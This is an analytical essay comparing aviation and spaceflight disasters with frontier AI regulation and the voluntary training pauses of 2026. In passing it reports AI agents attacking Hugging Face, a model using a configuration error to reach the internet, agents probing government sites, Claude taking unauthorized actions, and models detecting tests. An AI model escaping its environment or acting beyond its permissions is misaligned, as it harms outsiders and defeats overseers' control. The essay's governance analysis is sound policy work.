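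The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA could therefore complete that process without understanding what it was approving. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, so the FAA's power to approve could have done more for safety if the agency had delegated less of it.

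### Three regulators ground the MAX

A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. China's regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union's on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. According to the House committee, the FAA was the last civil aviation authority to do so.

The FAA says that it acted once it had evidence linking the crashes. New satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and wreckage showed that the second aircraft had been set up so that MCAS could have acted. Chinese and European regulators had already stopped flights without this evidence. Two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and the regulators considered that enough reason to ground the type until somebody could explain why. The FAA required evidence of danger before it would intervene, much as NASA's managers had before they would delay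 the Challenger launch.

Foreign regulators were a weaker check before the crashes. European regulators also accepted the MAX, and Boeing planned to describe MCAS to them in the same reassuring way. They recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of combined failures as part of the certification, but Boeing kept it internal.

The US grounding lasted just over 20 months. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency lifted it on 18 November 2020, on condition that airlines first modified each aircraft and trained their pilots. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and act only once each time the angle became too high. It had also limited how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, so that pilots could always overcome it. Airlines had to test the sensors on every aircraft before flying it again.

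More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, that would have occupied all 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office for about 17 months. The review uncovered a separate, extremely rare computer failure that could have required a quick response from the pilots, and Boeing added a monitor to deal with it.

Even then, Senate Commerce Committee staff found, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Europe allowed the MAX to fly again in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023. Each regulator reached its own conclusion, but all had reviewed the same data from Boeing.

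The FAA's ability to stop flights gave it much more influence than its fines did. Carlsmith estimated that the MAX crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining the company about $3.1 million for later safety violations, less than 1/6,000 of that cost.

### What Congress changed and what Boeing got back

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, addressed several of these failures. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. The FAA must approve the employees who act on its behalf, and can penalise managers who interfere with them. The agency must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

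The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still listed two as open in mid-2026. One of the two was to update the rule for new versions of old aircraft. That rule had allowed Boeing to assess many of the MAX's changes separately instead of examining how they worked together.

The FAA has meanwhile let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It had stopped the company from doing so for the MAX in 2019 and later for the 787. FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could issue some of these certificates again from 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with the agency. In July 2026 the FAA restored the authority for all new aircraft of both types. Airways' *FAA Restores Boeing Authority* notes that this authority applies to individual aircraft as they leave the factory, not to approval of the design.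 Boeing's wider authorisation to do certification work never ended, and the FAA renewed it in May 2025 for three years.

### What AI regulators can do

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the powers closest to the FAA's. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

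The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the office's approval to release a model.

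The American states have much less power. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 3% of revenue, while California's would be 0.005% of revenue for each violation.

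The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have no regulatory powers. They test models before release if the developer agrees.

| Power | FAA | EU AI Office | California and New York | UK and US institutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve before release | yes | no | no | no |
| Inspect or test | yes | yes | little or none | if the company agrees |
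| Demand data | yes | yes | mainly set reports | no |
| Stop use | yes | yes, through the Commission | no official can order it | no |
| Fine | yes | yes, through the Commission | yes, through legal action | no |

Three proposals before the US Congress in late 2026 would narrow the gap. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how the regulator would reach its decisions.

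- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

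A power to block models is harder to use without a safety standard. The FAA can reject an aircraft if its maker hasn't shown that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to argue from scratch why each model is too dangerous to release, probably against a company that knows the model better than they do.

#### Which models the rules cover

A regulator also has to know which products to examine. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and so imposes its strictest duties, if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers can make a model more capable after training, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might match one trained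 with 10^26 if it did much more computing when people used it.

The rules for the 737 had a similar weakness, because they let the FAA examine the MAX largely as a set of changes to an old design. FAA staff had no single document that fully described what MCAS had become. The computation used to train an AI model is easy to measure, but like the age of an aircraft design, it can be a poor guide to how closely a regulator should examine the model.

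#### Staff and money

The European Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff. That is nearly three times as many as the FAA had in its Boeing office, but the AI Office's staff cover every developer that sells in the EU, and some work on promoting AI instead of regulating it. If all 125 worked only on safety reviews, they could complete fewer than four a year as large as the FAA's 60,000-hour review of the MAX.

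The UK institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. It can test a model in great depth, as it did with Claude Mythos 5, but it has no power to require a developer to act on the results. The AI Office has that power but seems to have too few specialists for the number of companies it oversees. The FAA's experience suggests that a shortage of expert staff can force a regulator to delegate.

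### What it means to withdraw a model

When a regulator grounds an aircraft, airlines stop flying it. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it even more quickly. The company can cut off every customer within minutes, and can often switch them to an older model.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and age checks. The dispute concerned privacy, but it showed that one country can stop a hosted service without waiting for the developer's home government.

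Cutting off customers' access to a model doesn't stop the company from using it. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, was never on sale. Ansari notes that the EU's act applies to AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail how its duties apply to everyday internal use. To protect outsiders from such a model, a regulator would need the power to stop the company from running it and to check that it had stopped.

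The regulator would also have to decide when a withdrawn AI model could return to use. The FAA identified seven problems with the MAX and could check the fix for each. An AI developer might retrain a withdrawn model and release it under a new name within weeks. If nobody had explained the original failure, officials could judge the retrained model only by testing its behaviour.

Publishing a model's weights makes withdrawal much harder. A regulator can order the developer and model-sharing sites to remove the files, and order cloud companies to stop running the model, but it cannot retrieve copies from people's own machines. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% of them deleted it, 1,000 copies would remain, and their owners could make more.

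In January 2025 the same Italian authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But by then anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's best-known model, and the order could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and judged that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But the methods depend on the company running the model to cooperate. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards, although a cloud company can still apply its own checks from outside. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Regulators can therefore intervene most usefully before an open model is published, but only the EU's rules come close to giving them the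 means to do so.

### Would formal approval make AI regulators dependent too?

Before a model is released, AI regulators have less power than the FAA because none of them can withhold approval. After release, the comparison is less one-sided, because the EU can require a developer to withdraw a hosted model and can threaten fines far larger than those the FAA usually imposes.

Sceptics of regulatory approval can point to the MAX. The FAA had the strongest form of approval power, but lacked the staff and knowledge to use it well, so it relied on Boeing. An AI regulator might depend even more on the companies it oversees, because much of the knowledge of how to train frontier models is secret and belongs to a few companies, whereas aircraft engineers share a body of theory with the officials who check their work.

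Current arrangements for checking AI give some support to this view. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Companies that do share private information can strongly influence the timing and scope of an assessment, and what the assessors publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

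An approval based on the lowest level would have much the same weakness as the MAX's approval. It could do harm if the public took it as proof of safety. Regulators would probably also face pressure to approve models quickly, because delays could put their country's companies behind foreign rivals.

If AI regulators have access to a model, they can reduce this dependence by running it themselves thousands of times, an option the FAA's engineers lacked when they read Boeing's documents. The UK institute found Mythos 5's attacks this way. Models may detect that they are being tested, but the evidence at least does not come through the company's account.

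Several of the FAA's mistakes also came from missing information rather than a general lack of expertise. An engineer approved a handover without knowing that the system had changed, and Boeing did not have to submit a test result that contradicted its assumptions. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. Under that rule, the safety assessment of MCAS would have lapsed when Boeing raised the system's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and Boeing would have had to submit a new one.

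An AI regulator could apply this rule by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights it had tested, since any change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal changes to the tools or instructions around the model, which can matter just as much. Ansari also warns that a company could lie about which model it was running, so officials would need a way to check the company's computers as well as its paperwork.

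The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would address another part of the problem. Boeing paid the delegates who acted for the FAA, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on them. The delegates also had to try to settle difficult questions inside the company before taking them to the FAA. A government evaluator inside an AI company would see what the company's engineers see without depending on the company for a salary, but might still come to share its outlook or hope for a better-paid job there.

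Having several regulators could offer some protection against that. In 2019 China and Europe were less inclined than the FAA to give Boeing the benefit of the doubt, though they had no better evidence. The EU could act as a similar check on American frontier AI companies, provided it is willing to act before the American government does. Its officials would need their own access to the models. Otherwise they would be in the same position as the foreign regulators in 2017, who were independent of Boeing but learned about MCAS mainly from what Boeing chose to tell them.

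## The spacecraft deaths of 1967 and the AI pauses of 2026: stopping under rivalry

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, though no regulator required it. A company that stops voluntarily may lose ground to rivals that carry on, so the argument from engineering disasters predicts that it will be reluctant to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1967, when each lost a crew at the height of the race to the Moon. Both stopped flying people for at least a year and a half.

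### Two spacecraft in three months

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo spacecraft at Cape Kennedy in Florida. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, conditions in which nylon and Velcro burn fiercely. A fire broke out, the rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut, and all three men died. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket underneath had no fuel.

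President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon before the decade ended. NASA's review board found that the spacecraft arrived in Florida with 113 significant engineering changes outstanding, and that engineers ordered 623 more afterwards. Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalls in his memoir *Failure Is Not an Option* (2000) telling his staff that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule.

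The Soviet Union had flown no cosmonauts since March 1965, while the Americans had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi's history, describes the political pressure to fly the new Soyuz spacecraft. All three uncrewed tests had gone badly. Controllers could not properly control the first spacecraft, the second test ended in a fire on the launch pad, and the third spacecraft came down with a hole burnt through its heat shield. Soyuz 1 nevertheless launched with Vladimir Komarov aboard on 23 April 1967. A solar panel failed to open, and the next day the main parachute stayed in its container. The reserve parachute tangled, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground. Accounts differ over how strongly engineers had objected to the flight.

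American astronauts next flew on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire, and a cosmonaut flew on 26 October, 18 months after Komarov's death. NASA's review board never identified exactly what had started the fire, so engineers worked on the conditions that had made it deadly. They removed flammable material, added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad, and fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds.

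Neither country stopped its programme altogether. NASA launched its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, for the first time in November 1967 with nobody aboard, and the Soviet Union had docked two empty spacecraft a few days earlier. Both countries delayed the dangerous step of flying a crew and used the time to test.

In August 1968, NASA's managers began planning to send the second crewed Apollo flight, Apollo 8, around the Moon, partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because they feared the Soviet Union would get a crew there first. The Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, and several engines had failed on the second flight. Apollo 8 went well, but NASA had gone back to taking large risks within months of its return to flight.

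### Why both countries could stop

Only two countries were in the space race, and their governments paid for the programmes whether or not anyone flew. NASA had no customers who could switch to a Soviet spacecraft. The deaths were also impossible to ignore because the victims were national heroes.

Stopping also helped the Apollo programme compete in the race to the Moon. It could not land anyone there with a capsule that killed its crew, and another fatal accident could have ended public support. Because the programme itself suffered the loss, its managers had a strong reason to fix the spacecraft before flying again. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, can still be useful to its maker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed another company, and customers want agents to have the same persistence that made these ones dangerous.

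The United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed to pause crewed flights together. The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 while NASA was still rebuilding its spacecraft, and stopped only after its own disaster. From then on, pausing put each side at less of a disadvantage because the other was not flying people either. Each could also tell that the other had stopped, since a crewed launch is hard to hide from radar and radio receivers. People outside an AI company cannot observe its training runs in the same way.

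### What the AI companies paused

OpenAI announced the first of the 2026 pauses on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs continued.

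The company described "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This leaves the company less to spend on improving its models, and the expense continues after the pause ends.

Anthropic at first saw no need for a similar pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports its position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. On 27 August, Jackson and Ford criticised its silence. A few days later Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training, after the incidents it had reported in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause covered higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models and lasted several weeks. Anthropic had also stopped outside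 cybersecurity tests of those models.

The two companies' pauses may well have overlapped, but OpenAI could not have taken Anthropic's into account before Anthropic disclosed it. A company that pauses in secret may protect its reputation with customers, but it loses one of the main benefits of stopping, which is that a rival might feel able to stop too.

OpenAI paused training again in late September after an unreleased model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

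On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, which was at least six weeks. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

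| Company | Announced | What stopped | How long | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 18 August | reinforcement learning on models intended for release | two weeks, longer for the largest run | smaller runs and tests |
| Anthropic | 31 August | higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | several weeks, longer in some cases | lower-risk training |
| OpenAI | late September | training of its most advanced models | until 1 October | security testing |
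| Anthropic | 30 November | pre-training of the next model | at least six weeks | other research |

Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and temporarily limited its own staff's use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company might extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

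The 2026 pauses took place under intense commercial pressure, so the simplest version of the argument, that competition makes stopping impossible, is wrong. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public during the summer pauses, and they risked losing customers to more capable rivals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic announced its longest delay 11 days after its stock market debut, which had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

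### Six weeks that may delay the danger by days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports this estimate and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can still invent better training methods and improve the models they already have, and other companies carry on as before.

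Anthropic also announced an experiment that sounds smaller but could have a larger effect. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland expects that, if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each model helps build the next.

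These forecasts come from a mathematical model of events that have never happened, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. They also estimate only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, while Anthropic wanted the time to protect its weights from theft and improve alignment. A six-week delay is long enough to fix a security flaw that takes five weeks of work, whether or not it changes when some company builds a dangerous model. But six weeks at one company will hardly help if the underlying problem needs years of research, as Lifland believes.

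Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wants pacing that is "predictable" and "verifiable" instead of each company deciding as it goes along.

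### Rivalry between aircraft makers

Aviation shows that fierce competitors don't always race to adopt a risky technology. Will Hunt's 2020 study, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, attributes the industry's slow adoption of AI to its aversion to risk, a long history of tight regulation, and the difficulty of showing that software which learns will behave predictably. Airlines and manufacturers found it easier to use AI for jobs such as planning maintenance than for flying the aircraft. Under the certification rules, a company gained no advantage by being first with a system that no regulator would approve. The study predates today's most capable models and covers companies that use AI in a regulated product, whereas a company that sells the AI itself has no such certification rules to satisfy.

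Competition still did harm in aviation. In July 2011 American Airlines announced a huge order that included 260 Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, creating the 737 MAX, instead of designing a new aircraft. But when regulators grounded the MAX eight years later, Boeing's customers could not easily switch to Airbus. Airbus had about 7,500 aircraft on order at the end of 2019 and had delivered 863 that year, so a new customer might have waited years. A business that uses an AI model over the internet can often switch to another in a day.

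Few companies make large aircraft, and they work to international standards. Regulators often rely on each other's approvals, but an aircraft that lacks foreign approval is largely confined to its home market. Chinese airlines have flown the C919, a Chinese rival to the 737, since 2023, but in 2025 the head of the EU's aviation regulator said European approval would take another three to six years. A maker that skimped on safety to get ahead would therefore lose many potential customers.

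Frontier AI has more developers, and the leading American companies also have Chinese competitors. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If an American company with a 12-month lead stopped all its work for as long as NASA stopped crewed flights, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, it would end up more than 8 months behind. Published weights make the problem worse, because companies with less money can build on a model someone else paid to train, and no one can pause the copies already in circulation.

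The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear missiles in 1967, so a break in crewed spaceflight did not leave either much weaker militarily. An AI model that can find unknown software flaws could be directly useful for attack or defence, so a government may not want its own companies to stop working on one.

Rivalry can also be a reason to wait. If a spy could steal a new model's weights, finishing the model early might help a foreign competitor more than its maker. Anthropic's delay to secure its weights could therefore help the company in the race, as repairing its spacecraft helped NASA.

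Military rivalry does not rule out agreements either. On the day of the Apollo fire, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Amodei notes that in 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller commitment than the treaty, but it could help each side learn of the other's failures before repeating them.

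### When competition supports safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, explains when competing companies are likely to take enough care. Customers can reward safety if they can recognise it, and regulation or liability can punish carelessness. These incentives weaken when buyers can't judge the product or when other people bear the harm. Safety then becomes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all the companies took care, but each is tempted to do less than the others.

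Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Aircraft makers come closer than AI companies to meeting most of them.

| Condition | Airliners | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies trust each other to cooperate | regulators check every maker | companies can't see each other's training runs |
| All gain if all cooperate | passengers trust flying | the public trusts AI, and disasters are less likely |
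| Cooperating alone costs little | customers have few alternatives | customers can switch quickly |
| Cheating on the others gains little | nobody can sell an unapproved aircraft | a lead of months, which AI-assisted research might extend |
| All lose heavily if none cooperates | crashes put people off flying | the loss could be extreme, but companies disagree about how likely it is |

Governments and companies can change some of these conditions. A regulator that inspected every developer would give each company more reason to trust that the others were being careful, and a rule against releasing unapproved models would reduce the gain from cheating.

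In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can improve safety even without such rules, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice.

The summer pauses fit that account to some extent. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety, and Anthropic disclosed its pause within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic had already carried out the pause in response to its own incidents, so OpenAI's example may have affected only the disclosure. Companies also have most reason to copy practices that recruits, customers and journalists can see, and they may get no credit for a precaution deep inside a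 training process.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, raises a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, and that this pushes them to build more powerful models as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". The strategy helps only if the safety practices that rivals copy do more good than the speed Anthropic adds does harm, and nobody has measured either effect.

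### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate pause. Nolan reports more than 1,100 signatures, while Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) reports nearly 1,400. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

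*Coordinated Pausing* had earlier proposed a version of such a system. In its scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails must pause certain work. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They all resume only when adequate precautions are in place. If the two space programmes had followed this rule in 1967, the Apollo fire would have obliged Soviet managers to re-examine their own spacecraft before launching Komarov. Companies that agree to hold back products may break competition law, which helps explain why Anthropic has called for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as "verifiable".

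Amodei's essay proposes that Congress make some of this compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

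Lifland supports much of the plan but thinks it is too weak. If the 60-to-90-day wait started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland also prefers a limit on computing power because officials can measure it, whereas their judgement of whether a model's safeguards were good enough would be disputed.

Their deepest disagreement is about China. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He favours safety talks with China while continuing to restrict exports to it. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the US should pause AI research soon, show China that it is serious and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. A domestic slowdown may be enough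 if Amodei is right that careful companies can solve the safety problem within the lead they have, but it can't be enough if Lifland is right about the time needed.

According to Platformer, some investors object to any slowdown, which they see as an attempt by the leading companies to have rules written in their favour, or as a threat to developers who publish their models' weights. The first suspicion is reasonable, because a company in the lead gains if the law stops others from catching up. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their own training when no law required it.

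### What stopping costs

Rivalry has had a clearer effect on what companies will promise. Anthropic once promised to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it dropped that promise because one developer pausing while careless rivals continued "could result in a world that is less safe" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, 2026). Anthropic has since paused twice, but each time it chose what to stop and for how long.

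The reasoning behind that change can be put in numbers. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Suppose the company also has an even chance of being first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 70%. Now suppose that a pause would raise the company's own figure from 80% to 90% but make it less likely to finish first. If s is its new chance of being first, the overall chance becomes

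0.9 × s + 0.6 × (1 − s) = 0.6 + 0.3 × s.

This is higher than 70% as long as s stays above one third. By its own estimates, the company should accept a pause that cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 40%, but refuse one that cuts it to 30%. So in this example, rivalry limits how long a company will stop but doesn't rule out stopping. If the rival paused for equally long, s would stay at 50% and the overall chance would rise to at least 75%.

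The result depends heavily on the 60%. If the company thought its rival was as safe as itself, at 80%, any pause that made its own model safer would improve the overall outcome, and the only argument against pausing would be the commercial loss. The less a company trusts its rivals, the shorter the pause it can justify. But two companies can each believe the other is more careless, and at least one of them must be wrong. Outside inspection of both could correct such beliefs, and might make longer pauses acceptable even if the companies wanted to win just as much.

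The record so far suggests that rivalry discourages stopping but does not prevent it. The longest pause in frontier training with an announced length is at least six weeks at one company, compared with 18 months or more in each space programme. The AI pauses may be shorter partly because the failures were milder. Nobody is known to have died in the incidents of 2026, and a fatal one might lead to a longer pause. AI developers can also test a repair much faster than NASA could rebuild a spacecraft.

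Experts seem to think that governments and companies can reduce the danger from competition. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the panel estimated a 16.6% chance of a catastrophe caused by competition, but only 5% to 10% assuming practical safeguards.

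## Whether the differences make the comparison understate or overstate AI risk

In each of the seven cases, people went ahead because they wrongly believed something was safe. The cases differ in what could have exposed the mistake. The comparison understates AI risk where people are less likely to find and correct such mistakes in frontier AI than in engineering, and overstates it where they are more likely to.

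| Difference (case) | What people wrongly believed | Steps affected | Direction | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical theory (Comet) | a cabin that survived double pressure would not fail from fatigue | explain | understates | strong |
| Certification (Boeing 787) | overheating would stay in one battery cell | predict | understates | moderate |
| Testing (Mythos 5) | a model with safety training would leave outsiders alone | predict, notice | both ways | moderate |
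| Liability (GM switch) | a stalled engine was only an inconvenience | notice, correct | understates, mainly for very large harms | weak |
| Accident investigation (Hugging Face) | partial repairs made it safe to resume testing | explain | understates | moderate |
| Regulators' powers (737 MAX) | pilots would react to a false activation within four seconds | hold back | understates | moderate |
| Rivalry (spacecraft and AI pauses) | a launch rehearsal without fuel was not hazardous | hold back | understates | weak |

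The ratings in the last column are judgements. The evidence on physical theory is strong because engineers could calculate the stress in a Comet's skin, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI model. Certification gets a lower rating because the 787's certificate relied on a badly wrong estimate, so AI companies' lack of certification may matter less than it first seems. The evidence on liability is weak because courts have decided few AI cases and GM was slow to act even under well-established law. The evidence on rivalry comes from only two space programmes and a few months of AI pauses.

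Most rows point the same way, but several of them result from the lack of a theory, so they are not independent evidence. Without a theory, nobody can calculate a failure rate for a certificate, investigators can't extend their findings to the next model, and a regulator has little but test results to justify a refusal. A breakthrough in interpretability could therefore weaken several rows at once.

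### The argument from stronger safeguards

Boeing needed approval from a regulator that could have refused it, and competition still contributed to two crashes. Competition may be more dangerous in frontier AI, where no regulator can refuse approval, but that depends on how much the safeguards in aviation achieve.

Suppose competition leads companies to develop D dangerous products, and safeguards stop a share s of them. The number that reach the public is

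D × (1 − s).

Without safeguards, all D dangerous products would be released, which is 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many as with safeguards that stop a share s of them. If the safeguards stop 99% of dangerous products, an industry without them will release 100 times as many. If they stop only 10%, it will release about 1.1 times as many.

The 737 MAX crashes show that one dangerous product got past aviation's safeguards, but not how often those safeguards stop dangerous products. Taken alone, the crashes suggest that the safeguards were weak, in which case AI companies' lack of them would add little risk. The argument that the comparison understates AI risk therefore needs evidence that the safeguards usually worked. The best evidence is how rarely airliners crash despite fierce competition.

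We can't tell from the airlines' safety record which safeguards made flying safe. Besides regulation, airlines benefit from sound physical theory, trained pilots, decades of accident reports and passengers who are afraid of crashes. A rough comparison between aircraft and cars suggests that regulation helped. The FAA grounded the 787 on the day of the second battery failure, whereas American carmakers certify their own cars, and GM recalled its ignition switch more than ten years after the first complaint to the regulator. But the FAA may also have acted faster because smoke from a battery is much easier to recognise as a danger than a key that turns too easily.

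Only three of the five engineering cases involved outside approval. In the other two, GM certified its own cars, and the American and Soviet space programmes approved their own flights, so neither is an example of competition causing harm despite a strong regulator. They support a simpler comparison with AI companies, which also decide for themselves when a product is ready.

The argument also assumes that other things are equal. Suppose aviation's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous products, and AI companies, lacking those safeguards, release ten times as many. If AI companies could fix each product in a tenth of the time, and each did the same harm per day until it was fixed, the total harm would be the same. But if even one failure were unrecoverable, faster repairs would not make up for it.

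### What famous disasters leave out

Writers on AI risk leave out products that turned out well under the same competitive pressure as the ones that failed, so competition can look more destructive than it is.

Suppose an industry launches 1,000 products, of which 800 face strong competition and 200 face little. Eight of the first group and two of the second end in disaster. The disaster rate is 1% in both groups, so competition made no difference, but a writer who studied only the disasters would find strong competition in 80% of them. To show that competition does harm, researchers would have to count the successes as well as the disasters among both more and less competitive launches.

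Evidence about a disaster is also easier to find than evidence about a success. After a crash, lawyers and investigators read a company's old emails and discover that its engineers were in a hurry. The engineers of a successful product may have hurried just as much, but nobody has a reason to look.

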